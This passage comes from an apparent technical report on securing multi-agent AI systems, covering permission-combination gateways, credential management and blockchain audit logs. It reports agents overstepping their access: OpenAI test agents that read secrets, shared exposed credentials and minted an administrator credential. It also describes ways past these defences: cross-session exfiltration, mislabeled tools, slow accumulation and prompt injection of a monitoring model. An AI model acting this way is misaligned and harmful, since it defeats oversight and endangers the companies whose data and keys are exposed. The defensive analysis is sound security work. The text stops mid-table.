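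The direct harm cases that remain in InjecAgent are also single actions within the agent's permissions. Paying a forged invoice is one such action, and Muruaga leaves checks on details like the payee to other tools.

The zeros are less surprising than they look, because Muruaga wrote the forbidden pairs separately for each set of tests and corrected invalid rules before the final runs. Progent, a system with handwritten rules for each tool, also stopped every attack in the areas where the two were compared, and agents completed about as many tasks with either system. Forbidden combinations may therefore be a convenient way to write the rules, but these tests don't show that simpler rules would have failed. The benchmarks also provide little evidence about groups of agents. Muruaga checked delegation mainly with 99 prepared scenarios, in chains of two to eight steps, and all of them had the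 expected result.

The share of legitimate tasks that agents completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person who approved those actions. Under the stricter setting, success at banking tasks fell from 68.8% to 50.0%, so agents failed at more than a quarter of the tasks they would otherwise have completed. A company would notice these failures every day but might never notice an attack that the gateway had stopped.

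### An incomplete list and a second session

Muruaga's threat model assumes that an attacker controls only one agent, tool server or other party in the chain. This assumption matters little within a session, because the gateway records the actions of all the agents together. Two compromised agents therefore can't combine a forbidden pair any more than one can. It matters much more that no attacker controls the gateway or the list.

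The list of forbidden combinations has to be complete. When Muruaga removed a single pair, the success rate of data theft in InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. The list for AgentDojo's office tasks sorts 32 tools into eight types of action. A person can review the 28 possible pairs of types in an afternoon, but there are also 336 ordered sequences of three different types. Muruaga's list contains seven pairs and eight longer sequences. It covers every forbidden outcome that Muruaga identified, but it may not cover every harmful one.

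Even a complete list fails if a tool has the wrong label. In Agent Security Bench, another set of tests, 30% of the "stealthy" attacks succeeded because two data-export tools were labeled "write" instead of "send outside". With the right label, a pair already on the list would have stopped both.

With many agents, the gateway also has to check requests one at a time. If the payroll agent asks to read the payroll folder just as the mail agent asks to send a message, the gateway could check each request against an empty history and approve both. All the agents in a session therefore have to wait for one shared record, much as they do for a shared spending counter.

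The most serious limitation is that the gateway's history ends with the session. Muruaga tested an attack that read data in one session and sent it in another, and the gateway allowed it, as the design predicts. In the firm, the payroll agent might run on Monday and the mail agent on Tuesday. The salary list would still be in the shared folder, but the gateway would no longer have a record of anyone reading it.

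Per-session limits can miss slow accumulation by many agents. Suppose a rule lets each agent read at most 50 customer records in a session. If 20 agents each run three sessions a day, they can read 3,000 records a day, or 90,000 over 30 days, without breaking the rule or making any single session look unusual.

Muruaga suggests tracking combinations across sessions in future versions. But if the history never expired, one agent reading the payroll folder would permanently stop every agent from sending mail outside the firm. The firm would have to decide how long the gateway should keep the history, and an attacker could wait until it expired. More precise labels on the data would help, because the gateway could then block only messages that might contain payroll data.

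*FactGate* (2026) describes a gateway that counts the data agents obtain across a family of related tasks. All the tasks delegated from one original task share a ledger of the facts already obtained. Only new facts count against the family's limit, so splitting the work among more agents doesn't raise the total they can obtain. However, a person has to approve each delegation in the prototype. The count also doesn't carry over between original tasks, so someone who starts a second one gets a new ledger.

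There is little evidence about how well any defense handles harm that builds up over several sessions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and sorted them by how long an attack takes. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested threats that accumulate across sessions. Chu classified the papers without a second person to check the categories.

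### Counting influence over other agents

The methods so far start from what each agent can do with its own permissions. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) argues that they should also count what an agent can get other agents to do. For example, an agent may have no access to the payroll folder but be able to approve another agent's access to it. An ordinary review would list only the second agent.

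Parisel's alternative to least privilege, called least autonomy, starts with a map of influence. Agent U can influence agent V if U can write to something that V reads. If two agents can exchange messages directly, Parisel assumes that each can influence the other, because even a helper that only answers questions can put misleading text in its answers. An agent's effective autonomy is then the set of all its own actions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through others:

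E(U) = union of A(V) for U itself and every V that U can reach

A(V) is the set of actions that V may take. This definition extends Miller and Shapiro's distinction between permission and authority to networks of agents.

Nearly every agent in a large company can probably reach nearly every other, so counting all influence would be of little use. Parisel keeps only the links that span distant parts of the organization. The distance between two actions depends on where their resources sit in the company's hierarchy:

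d(a, b) = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a factor between 1 and 2 that rises with their sensitivity. In Parisel's example, a sensitive resource in a branch's finance division is 1.75 × 1/8 = 0.21875 away from one in the same branch's engineering division. Two sensitive resources in the same finance team are 1.75 × 1/128, or about 0.014, apart. The security team chooses the threshold above which a link counts.

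A system satisfies least autonomy if no agent's effective autonomy covers actions that are too far apart, the company has explicitly allowed every link that counts, and no two agents form a dangerous combination. One such combination arises when an agent can influence the agent that approves its requests. For example, a requesting agent writes evidence to a queue that the approving agent reads, and the approval releases something the requesting agent can then use. Both agents stay within their individual limits, so only an analysis of the pair reveals the problem.

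The result depends heavily on the threshold. Parisel sets it at 0.21875, the same value as the link between these two agents. With a threshold of 0.22, the link would no longer count and the test would miss the combination.

The rule for shared resources can also miss the firm's shared folder. It measures the distance between what the first agent can write and what the second can read. If the payroll agent can write only to the shared folder, and the mail agent reads only that folder, the distance is zero, and any threshold above zero removes the link. The measure leaves out the permissions to read the payroll folder and send mail, which are what make the case dangerous. Treating the agents as able to message each other would include both permissions, so a security team that uses this method should probably treat any agents that share a folder this way.

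Parisel offers a theory with one invented example and no measurements. The theory describes permissions at one moment, without the order of events, so it can't show whether a risky combination will ever occur. It also assigns zero distance between reading a file and deleting it, because both actions concern the same resource. For 100 agents with 50 actions each, the calculation takes at most about 25 million comparisons, which a laptop can do in seconds. Collecting the inputs takes much longer, because the security team needs a current inventory of every agent and everything it can read, write, approve and send.

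## Monitoring the keys of a large number of agents

Every check on combined permissions needs a current list of what each agent can reach, and someone has to compile it. For each credential, whoever runs the agents has five jobs:

1. Find it, wherever people or programs have stored it.
2. Name its owner, which means both the agent that uses it and the person who answers for it.
3. Know what it opens.
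4. See when the agent uses it, and for what.
5. Withdraw it when the agent no longer needs it or someone may have copied it.

The later jobs depend on the earlier ones. An operator has to find a key before canceling it, and has to know what the key is for to tell whether canceling it will stop an old experiment or next week's payroll.

### Fifty agents with four keys each

The small firm's owner can keep track of one assistant's five credentials on a sheet of paper. Suppose a larger company runs fifty agents with four keys each. That makes 200 keys, which one person could review in a day or two. But permissions can combine, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of keys:

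pairs: 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900

triples: 200 × 199 × 198 / 6 = 1,313,400

At one minute each, the pairs would take 332 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work, and the triples would take more than ten years. The next key the company issues would add 200 pairs and 19,900 triples.

Reviewing the agents one at a time misses nearly all of the pairs of keys. Each agent's four keys form six pairs, so fifty separate reviews cover 300 pairs. The other 19,600 pairs each involve two agents, as with the salary list in the shared folder.

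Most of these combinations are harmless, and many are alike. If the company runs ten copies each of five designs, it has only 20 kinds of key and 190 pairs of different kinds. A person could check those pairs in an afternoon and forbid the dangerous ones. But this works only if the copies are identical. If someone gave one copy an extra permission to fix an urgent problem, the reviewer will miss it unless the list of permissions is up to date.

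### Finding the keys

The largest published counts of leaked credentials come from GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding them. It searches public code on GitHub for secrets (passwords, keys and tokens). Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28,649,024 new secrets in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Since 2021, the yearly number has grown by 152%, while the number of active developers has grown by 98%.

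These figures cover all kinds of software and include 1,275,105 keys for AI services, up 81% in a year. GitGuardian also found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to their tools. In a blog post about the report, GitGuardian (2026) says that 2,117 of these secrets were valid and that popular setup guides often recommend putting keys directly in such files.

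Code written with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate, but the tool may not be the cause. Beginners may be more likely both to use AI tools and to leak keys, and more than half of GitHub's active developers in 2025 had published code there for the first time that year.

A company that searches only its public code for exposed secrets will miss most of them. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal code repositories, compared with 5.6% of public ones. About 28% of the incidents it handled occurred only outside code, in chat and other collaboration tools. In a survey by 1Password, which sells a password manager, 20% of developers shared credentials by email or Slack, and 43% didn't use a dedicated program to store them.

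Keys also accumulate on individual machines. GitGuardian examined the computers compromised in the 2025 Shai-Hulud 2 campaign and found that 44% held more than ten secrets. Most were shared machines that build and test software, so no one's personal password list would have included their keys.

People often don't cancel a leaked key even after it is found. GitGuardian retested secrets that were valid when it detected them in 2022, and 64% still worked. For secrets from 2025, the share was 77%. If owners responded to leaks from both years alike, most of those who replaced a leaked key did so within about a year, and few of the others did so later. GitGuardian says teams put off replacing keys because it can interrupt a running service.

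The 64% figure covers only keys whose validity GitGuardian can test. GitGuardian has no automatic test for 46% of critical secrets, such as passwords and private keys that don't follow a standard format, and an operator may not know which service to check them against.

### Owners and former owners

Postman, which makes software for building and testing connections between programs, asked nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives about AI agents. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*, reports the results. A quarter of the organizations already had agents calling their services in production. The survey also asked how they managed those agents:

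| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Haven't worked out how agents' credentials and identity should work | about 40% |
| Have no formal process for managing agents | about 33% |
| Give every agent its own identity | about 33% |
| Let agents use the same credentials as any other program | about 30% |
| Keep a list of their agents | under 25% |
| Monitor what their agents do | under 25% |
| Have a process for retiring an agent | 9% |

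In Postman's survey, 43.2% of companies that call themselves "API-first" let agents share ordinary credentials, against 23.0% of companies that weren't API-first at all. API-first means designing the connections between programs before the programs themselves. The API-first companies allowed more sharing even though they were more likely to keep an inventory and name an owner for each agent. Pogorelec attributes the greater sharing to the larger number of agents they run. Postman's researchers warn that the survey shows only a correlation, and that executives, who may not know what their teams do every day, made up much of the API-first group.

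Chehab (2026), in *Enterprises*, presents Postman's own product, Passport, as a way to end "credential sprawl", the uncontrolled spread of keys, so Postman's figures, like GitGuardian's and 1Password's, should be treated as rough indications. The same caution applies to the Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security*, in which more than six in ten organizations had already revoked or replaced agents' credentials because they suspected exposure. More than two-thirds suspected that agents had accessed data beyond their intended scope, but organizations may suspect this either because their monitoring found signs of it or because they have no monitoring to rule it out.

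OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common security risks, published one for non-human identities in 2025. Its ten risks, which the unofficial translation *OWASP Non-Human Identities Top 10 ja* gives with their English names, mostly match the operator's five jobs:

| Job | Risks, with their rank on the list |
|---|---|
| Find the key | secret leakage (2) |
| Name its owner | reuse of one identity by several programs (9), use of a program's identity by people (10) |
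| Know what it opens | vulnerable third-party identities (3), too many privileges (5), insecure cloud settings (6), poor separation of environments such as testing and production (8) |
| See its use | none |
| Withdraw it | improper offboarding (1), long-lived secrets (7) |

The remaining risk, insecure authentication (4), concerns how programs log in. Improper offboarding, which OWASP ranks first, means leaving a program's access in place after the program or its owner has gone. Only 9% of the companies in Postman's survey have a process for retiring agents.

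Finding out what a key opens is harder for an agent than for an ordinary program, because the answer depends on the task. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes three questions that people who deploy agents increasingly face: which tools an agent should have for a task, which data it may process, and whether that combination of tools and data stays within what the task requires. A list of permissions can answer at most the first two. Kurtz and Krawiecka argue that most companies settle the third without noticing, when they first set up an agent's access.

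### What a single snapshot misses

An audit usually records the permissions that agents have on one day. It doesn't show which permissions an agent had last month and may have again next month. It also doesn't show that an agent accumulated a long list of permissions through small additions, each approved separately.

Parisel (2026), in *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, tracked permissions in a large Azure tenant (one organization's part of Microsoft's cloud) using about 100 snapshots taken over roughly a year. About 11,000 non-human identities had permissions at the start, and another 20,000 appeared later. These identities include automated accounts of every kind, and the study doesn't report how many belonged to AI agents.

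Parisel's method has three steps:

1. At each snapshot, put identities into the same group if they have the same roles at the same level of the organization's hierarchy. Each group has one permission profile.
2. Draw an arrow from one profile to another whenever an identity changes from the first to the second between two snapshots.
3. Look for circuits, which are sets of profiles where the arrows lead from any profile to any other.

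Parisel calls a circuit an oscillator if every arrow has a direct reverse, and a ratchet if at least one doesn't. In a ratchet, for example, an account might go straight from Reader, which can only view resources, to Owner, which has full control and can give others access. To get back to Reader, it first has to become a Contributor, which can change resources. An auditor who checks the account while it is a Reader will rate it as low-risk, but Parisel argues that its risk is that of the most powerful profile in the circuit, here Owner.

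Parisel's test won't flag accounts that gain permissions and never lose any, although the word "ratchet" suggests that it would. The test detects ratchets only in circuits, and the profiles of these accounts form no circuit because they never return to where they started. Within a circuit, the arrow without a reverse may even lower an account's permissions. To find accounts whose permissions only grow, an operator can compare this month's permissions with those of a year ago.

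Most permissions in the tenant didn't behave like ratchets. Parisel sorted related profiles into families, and 88.7% of the families had only one profile at the end. But 132 of the roughly 1,200 identities in the most active family repeatedly showed the ratchet pattern. In another family, five of about 20 identities had ratchets of exactly the same shape, which suggests a common cause, such as one script that sets up all five accounts.

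Parisel then tested how much history it takes to recognize a ratchet. The test first used periods of many lengths to decide which identities had a lasting pattern, leaving out the borderline ones. It then checked whether a single short period gave the same answer. These are the results for the largest active family:

| Snapshots in the short period | Ratchets found | Ratchets missed | False alarms |
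|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 93 | 39 | 6 |
| 18 | 94 | 25 | 0 |
| 21 | 95 | 22 | 0 |

This test is weaker than a back-test of early detection, which is what Parisel calls it. By Parisel's definitions, all the periods end at the same snapshot, so the short period is the latest part of the longer ones, not an earlier stage. The test therefore shows that results from recent history usually agree with results from a longer stretch of the same history, but not that a pattern seen in spring will continue in autumn. Parisel acknowledges that no separate period was held back for testing, and treats the results as an upper limit on how well the method could perform on new data.

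The study also covers only one tenant, and Parisel didn't check whether any ratchet had led to a security incident. Some ratchets may be ordinary maintenance jobs that need more access once a month.

The study shows that an inventory should record a history for each account, including the date of each change and who made it. If two accounts exchange profiles, so that one loses its Owner role and the other gains it, the same profiles still exist, and an operator who tracks only the profiles will see no change.

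### Alerts that are mostly false

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorized access to its research systems and to those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that one agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and shared them with others. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that agents also read 956 secrets stored at OpenAI, and that one run used signing-key material left by earlier agents to create a new administrator credential. On-call staff had received an alert on June 27 but decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials in early July and resumed testing. It began stopping the test runs on July 19, after another alert.

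Even with a good detector, most alerts can be false, because misuse is rare. Suppose the company's fifty agents use their keys 100,000 times a day, and ten of those are misuse. A detector that catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 1% of normal uses raises nine true alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in a hundred is real. At five minutes per alert, investigating them all would take about ten people working full-time.

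In general, if m is the share of uses that are misuse, d the share of misuse that the detector catches, and f the share of normal uses that it wrongly flags, then

share of alerts that are real = d × m / (d × m + f × (1 − m))

When m is tiny, f matters far more than d. A detector that caught all ten cases of misuse would still have only about 1% real alerts. Reducing the number of false alarms does much more:

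| Normal uses wrongly flagged | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

The operator could reach roughly the last row by treating a use as suspicious only if two different checks flag it. If each check wrongly flags 1% of normal uses and the errors are independent, both flag only 0.01%. Together they would also catch less misuse, about 81%. But the errors may not be independent. For example, an agent that works through the night to finish a large job may trigger both a check on working hours and a check on the number of requests.

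False alarms can also come in batches. All six in Parisel's test came from accounts with the same permission profile, so an investigator who grouped alerts by profile would have had one case to examine instead of six. This clustering also makes the rows without false alarms weaker evidence of a low false alarm rate. With 21 snapshots, the test had just under 600 identities that were not lasting ratchets. Even if their errors were independent, a true rate of about 0.5% could have produced no false alarms in a group that small. Among 31,000 identities, the same rate would produce about 155.

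Decoy keys, which GitGuardian sells as "honeytokens", avoid most of this problem. They look like real credentials but give access to nothing. No legitimate job uses them, so nearly every alert means that a person or program has tried a key it found. AI agents sometimes use credentials that nobody gave them, which is worth knowing even when the agent meant no harm. But a decoy can't detect the misuse of a key that an agent is supposed to have.

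The operator could let the detector suspend keys automatically, without waiting for an investigator. In the case shown in the first row of the table, this would stop about 1,000 legitimate actions a day. Automatic suspension makes more sense for a key that can empty the company account than for one that can only read the weather forecast, because a false alarm delays work by an hour in either case, while an undetected theft of the first key would do far more damage.

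### Which keys to revoke first

If someone has copied several keys, the operator has to decide which to cancel first, because some keys can create others. Suppose an administrator key A can create any other key, B can create keys for one project, and D is an ordinary key that B created. If the operator cancels D first, whoever has B can replace it. If the operator cancels A first, then B, then D, nobody can use the copied keys to replace the canceled ones.

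For a larger collection, the operator can draw an arrow from each key to every key that it can create, renew or read, and cancel each key before the ones it points to. That usually gives this order:

1. signing keys and administrator credentials, which can create access for any agent
2. refresh tokens and tokens that allow delegation, which can renew access or pass it on
3. keys that open stores of other secrets
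4. ordinary keys for one service

An operator who cancels a program's ordinary keys before its administrator key can waste hours, because the program can use the administrator key to create new ones in seconds. Canceling 200 keys by hand at two minutes each takes nearly seven hours.

Sometimes cancelling stolen keys one at a time fails in any order. If two stolen administrator keys can each create administrator keys, the thief can use whichever is still valid to replace the other. The operator then has to stop the service that issues keys, cancel both, and search the service's records for every key issued since the suspected theft. While the service is down, no agent can renew its access. If the agents use five-minute tokens, every agent will stop working within five minutes, including those unconnected to the theft.

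Canceling the key to a store of secrets stops further reading, but secrets a thief has already copied still work. The operator has to replace every secret in the store at the services that accept it, which for a large store means hundreds of changes. Canceling a parent key may also leave its child keys valid, as with exchanged tokens, so the operator has to check each service's rules or cancel the child keys individually.

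A planned replacement follows a different order, because the operator wants to avoid interruptions. The safest way is to issue the new key, move the agents over to it, wait until the log shows no further use of the old one, and only then cancel the old key. This is easy if each agent has its own key. If agents share a key with a dozen other programs, the operator may overlook one of those programs until the key is cancelled and the program stops working.

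Access can also return after the operator removes it. If a script makes an account an Owner every month, removing the role works only until the script runs again. Parisel conjectures that lasting removal requires lowering every profile in the circuit, not just the current one, but hasn't tested this. Changing the script would be more direct, if someone can find it.

### The monitor's own access

A program that does all five jobs for the operator has to log in to every service to list the keys, read every log to see how they are used, and have administrator rights to cancel them. The company may end up with one credential more powerful than any of the 200 the program protects.

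Kurtz and Krawiecka report that the credentials of companies that manage privileged access were among the main targets of Silk Typhoon, a state-sponsored espionage campaign. The 956 secrets that OpenAI's agents read included credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool.

A monitor can also do damage without an attacker. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its monitoring software. The update crashed millions of Windows computers because the software had deep access to each of them. Kurtz and Krawiecka put the losses at $5.4 billion to $10 billion.

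One way to limit the danger is to divide the work among several programs, each with only the access its job requires:

| Job | Access needed | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the inventory | names, owners and permissions, but not the keys themselves | learn which keys are worth stealing |
| Recognize leaked keys | a hash of each key | very little, if the keys are long and random |
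| Watch for misuse | permission to read the logs | read any private data in the logs |
| Cancel keys | permission to cancel but not create | stop every agent |
| Replace keys | permission to create keys | act as any agent |

Only the last job requires the power to grant access, and the operator can protect that power by splitting the key among several approvers. The jobs can be separated this way only on services that offer such narrow permissions. If a service has a single administrator role, the program that cancels its keys can also create them.

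Kurtz and Krawiecka want agents to have no credentials between tasks. A service would issue each key when a task starts and cancel it when the task ends. If the company's agents needed each of their 200 keys for half an hour a day, an average of about four would exist at any moment, and a thief would find little to steal from the agents. But the issuing service could create any of the 200 keys at any time, so a thief would target that service instead.

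Many companies will want an AI model to read the logs, since no person can read 100,000 entries a day. The entries may contain text from emails and web pages, so the monitoring model is open to prompt injection too. An attacker could use this to make the model overlook a theft or, if the model can cancel keys, shut down the company's agents. A separate program that doesn't read the logged text should therefore cancel keys under fixed rules, and record each cancellation in a log that neither the model nor the operator can rewrite unnoticed.

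## Blockchains as logs and as gates for agent actions

Witnesses can catch an operator who rewrites a log, but the operator still decides what goes into it and can shut it down. A blockchain is a shared append-only record. Many computers agree on each new entry under fixed rules, so no single operator has that control. Developers have proposed using blockchains with AI agents as logs, which preserve a record of what agents did, and as gates, which run a program that approves or refuses each action beforehand.

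### How many computers agree on one record

A blockchain groups its entries, called transactions, into blocks. Each block contains the hash of the one before it, much like an ordinary hash chain, but many computers, called nodes, each keep a copy of the blockchain and use a consensus protocol to agree on the next block.

Hyperledger Fabric is open-source software for running a blockchain among known organizations. LF Decentralized Trust's *Hyperledger Fabric v3* describes its newest consensus protocol, SmartBFT:

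1. A program with something to record sends its transaction to all the ordering nodes, which decide the order of transactions.
2. One of these nodes, the leader, bundles the waiting transactions into a block and sends it to the others.
3. The nodes exchange two more rounds of messages, with every node writing to every other, and then treat the block as final.
4. If the leader stops working properly, the others replace it.

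The protocol works as long as fewer than a third of the ordering nodes are dishonest, so tolerating F dishonest nodes takes 3F + 1 in total. With four nodes, one can be dishonest, and three have to agree on each block. If a dishonest leader shows different nodes different blocks for the same position, it can't get two of those blocks approved. Any two groups of three share at least 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 nodes, and at least one of those two is honest and won't approve more than one block for the same position.

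The same overlap protects readers of a witnessed log. But witnesses only check that a log has grown consistently, while ordering nodes also choose between conflicting transactions. To rewrite an old entry, a dishonest member would have to get the other members to replace their copies too.

Before version 3, Fabric could tolerate ordering nodes that crashed but not malicious ones. A malicious node could create another form of split view by showing different participants transactions in different orders, which someone could use to spend the same money twice.

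### Who has to be trusted

The European Data Protection Board brings together the EU's privacy regulators. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) classify blockchains by who may take part. On a public permissionless chain, such as Bitcoin or Ethereum, anyone can read, write or create blocks.

One person could start thousands of nodes, so a public chain can't give each node one vote. Bitcoin uses proof of work, in which nodes compete to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing. Ethereum uses proof of stake, in which a node's chance of creating the next block depends partly on how much of the chain's currency it holds. Users don't have to choose or know any operator, but they have to trust that no group controls most of the computing power or the stake.

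On a permissioned chain, an authority, which can be one company or a group, decides who may take part. Users have to trust it to admit members who are independent of each other. With SmartBFT, they also have to trust that more than two-thirds of the ordering nodes are honest. If one company runs all the nodes, it can rewrite the record much as the operator of an ordinary log can. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) warns that many cryptocurrency projects are "decentralized in name only" and notes that blockchains don't keep their contents confidential by default.

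### Companies that share no trusted operator

The case for a blockchain is strongest when several organizations need a common record and don't trust any one of them to keep it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives an example in which one organization's agent delegates a task to another's, the result is harmful, and the organizations disagree about whether it was authorized.

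In the travel example, suppose Skyway buys two nonrefundable tickets. Atlas's operator says it canceled Skyway's permission before the purchase, and Skyway's operator says the cancellation came afterward. The airline recorded only the purchase. Each company could have edited its own log, and none would accept another's server as neutral. If all three had sent their cancellations and purchases to a shared chain, they would have one order of events that none of them could change alone.

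A shared chain can also prevent some disputes. The coordinator's four helpers, for example, could overspend their budget because nobody kept a running total. A smart contract, which is a program that the chain's nodes run, can keep that total for several companies. On Fabric, a payment goes through three steps, which *What Blocks My Blockchain's Throughput?* (2024) describes:

1. Execute: computers belonging to the members, called peers, try out the contract on the proposed payment and sign the result.
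2. Order: the ordering nodes put the signed proposals into blocks.
3. Validate: the peers check each transaction for conflicts with earlier ones.

If $1,500 remains and two helpers each propose to spend $1,400 at the same time, both proposals can pass step 1. The peers then accept whichever comes first in the block and reject the other, because the balance has changed. An airline that releases the tickets after step 1 could therefore do so for a payment that fails at step 3.

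The ordering nodes sign blocks without checking whether the transactions are valid, and rejected transactions stay on the ledger. An auditor who finds a payment there has to check whether the peers accepted it.

### A contract that approves every action

Jan, Razzaqi and colleagues (2025), in *A Blockchain-Monitored Agentic AI Architecture for Trusted Perception–Reasoning–Action Pipelines*, built a system in which a smart contract on a Fabric chain has to approve what agents do. They tested it with simulated services for health monitoring, restocking and traffic signals. An order for new stock might go through these steps:

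1. An agent reads the stock levels, and the system records a hash of them on the chain.
2. Other agents plan the order, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.
3. A supervising agent sends the contract the agent's name, the type of action, the details of the order and the hash from step 1.
4. The contract checks that the agent is on a list of permitted agents and that the order is within the limits for that type of action. It refuses the order if either check fails.
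5. If both checks succeed, the contract saves the proposal to the ledger and announces its approval.
6. Another agent, which waits for these announcements, places the order and records a hash of the result.

Jan and colleagues compared this system with one that sent the agents' actions straight to the services:

| | Without the chain | With the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time per decision | 1.42 seconds | 1.82 seconds |
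| Transactions per second | about 55 | about 45 |
| Unsafe actions blocked | 0 | 14 |

The blockchain steps took 350 to 450 milliseconds of each decision, while the agents' reasoning took 900 to 1,200. Response times rose by 11% to 18% when the number of agents increased from 5 to 50, and beyond 50 requests began to queue. An extra 0.4 seconds hardly matters for an order of warehouse stock, so the delay alone is no reason to reject the design.

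### What blocked the 14 actions

Jan and colleagues conclude that blockchain validation can prevent dangerous actions that nobody is monitoring, but the system they compared it with had no policy check and carried out every action, including the unsafe ones. The contract blocked 14 actions by checking them against a list of agents and a set of limits, which an ordinary program can also do.

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes such a program, which is part of a system called Omega. A rule engine outside the agent checks each call to a tool or another agent and returns an error if the rules forbid it. Omega records these decisions in a tamper-evident log built in protected memory. The CapSeal broker also checks requests without a blockchain. It added far less delay in its own test, though that test used different equipment and tasks.

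A fairer experiment would compare a system without rules, one with the rules in an ordinary program, and one with the same rules in a smart contract. The two systems with rules should block the same 14 actions. They would differ only if someone tampered with the rules or the records, and Jan and colleagues report no test of tampering.

Their network also had only one ordering service, and they don't report that independent organizations ran any part of it. A single operator of the ordering service could omit or delay proposals. The experiment therefore didn't measure the overhead of reaching agreement among organizations that distrust each other.

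Ordering on one node may not have made the test much faster. Fabric's single-node option, Solo, is meant for development and testing, according to *Understanding the Scalability of Hyperledger Fabric* (2021). Wang and Chu (2020), in *Performance Characterization and Bottleneck Analysis of Hyperledger Fabric*, found no significant difference in performance between Solo and two options that can survive crashes. SmartBFT, which protects against dishonest nodes, has longer delays and uses more bandwidth, according to LF Decentralized Trust, which recommends at least seven ordering nodes for real use.

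The contract also can't stop an agent that ignores it. In Jan and colleagues' design, the agent in step 6 already has access to the services and waits for approval before using them. If someone takes over that agent, it can place orders without approval. As with a log, either the service or a broker that holds the only credentials has to make the gate impossible to bypass.

The gate's records also leave gaps. In the published algorithm, the contract saves a proposal only after both checks succeed. The contract reports a violation and names the agent if an order exceeds the limits, but only returns a refusal if the agent isn't on the list. An investigator who suspects an agent of probing the limits would want the full details of the rejected proposals.

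### Forty-five transactions a second

If a company ran 10,000 agents and each acted once every ten seconds, they would make 1,000 requests a second, about 22 times what the test system could handle. The queue would grow by 955 requests every second. After an hour, it would hold more than 3.4 million requests, and a new one would take about 21 hours to reach the front.

The chain might need more capacity than that. Jan and colleagues' contracts have separate functions for recording an observation, proposing an action and recording its effect. If an agent used all three for every action, 1,000 actions would require 3,000 transactions.

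But the limit of 45 transactions a second is specific to this system, which managed only about 55 even without the chain. *FastFabric* (Gorenflo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) redesigned parts of Fabric and raised its throughput from 3,000 to 20,000 transactions a second. SmartBFT has reached 2,000 with four ordering nodes, which would be enough for 1,000 actions a second if each action took one transaction, but not if each took three. *Understanding blockchain* (2022) cites one study in which Fabric's throughput stopped rising at about 140 transactions a second. Because these results vary so much, a company would have to measure its own contracts on its own network.

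Throughput also depends on how many members have to check each action. Wang and Chu found that the execution step scaled well when any one peer's signature was enough, but not when every peer had to sign. Companies that distrust each other are likely to want every member's signature, which is slower.

The company could use the chain only for actions that move money or delete data, and check the rest with ordinary programs. If one action in a hundred moves money or deletes data, the 10,000 agents would together send the chain ten requests a second, which even the test system might handle.

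### One fingerprint for a whole batch

Bindschaedler and colleagues use a blockchain much more sparingly. Their recorder keeps the log on ordinary computers and publishes only a fingerprint of each batch of entries:

1. For each action, the recorder writes down what the agent proposed, which rules applied, whether a person approved it, what ran and what changed.
2. It adds the entry to a hash chain.
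3. After every 100 entries, say, it builds a Merkle tree with the root Mₜ.
4. It combines this root with the previous batch's fingerprint: Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁).
5. It publishes Rₜ, which takes 32 bytes, on a public chain, along with a reference to the previous fingerprint.

Anyone who later receives an entry and its Merkle proof can recompute Rₜ and compare it with the published value. If the operator drops a whole batch, the next fingerprint is no longer consistent with the one before it.

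The researchers measured the work required to publish a fingerprint in 100 transactions on a test network. They then estimated the price on Ethereum and on a rollup, a cheaper chain that relies on Ethereum for final settlement. For 100,000 actions at one per second, they got these figures:

| Actions per batch | Time between fingerprints | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on a rollup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
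| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | about 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

These estimates depend on assumed fees and an assumed price for Ethereum's currency, both of which change constantly. But the cost depends on the number of fingerprints, not the number of actions. If the company with 10,000 agents published one fingerprint a minute, each would cover 60,000 actions. At the same prices, the company would pay about $3.30 a day on a rollup or $9,900 on Ethereum. The Merkle proof for any one action would contain 16 hashes, or 512 bytes.

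The recorder handled a typical entry in about 48 microseconds. Every hundredth entry took about 30 milliseconds because the recorder also had to build the tree and sign a transaction. In ordinary use, it could send that transaction in the background while the agent kept working.

This cheaper design doesn't block any actions. If the firm's assistant pays a forged invoice five seconds after one fingerprint, the next fingerprint will preserve the record of the payment, but the money will already be gone. An intruder who takes over the recorder can also change any entry written since the last fingerprint. With one fingerprint a minute, that is up to 60,000 of the company's entries.

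This period grows if the chain becomes unavailable, because the agents keep working in the meantime. Many rollups rely on a single computer to order their transactions. If that computer fails or rejects a fingerprint, the operator can submit it directly through Ethereum. A dishonest operator can also delay publication on purpose, so someone has to watch for late fingerprints.

### Would another kind of log have caught the fork?

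Bindschaedler and colleagues tested four kinds of tampering at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. These are the shares that their system detected:

| Tampering | Hash chain only | With Merkle batches | With published fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
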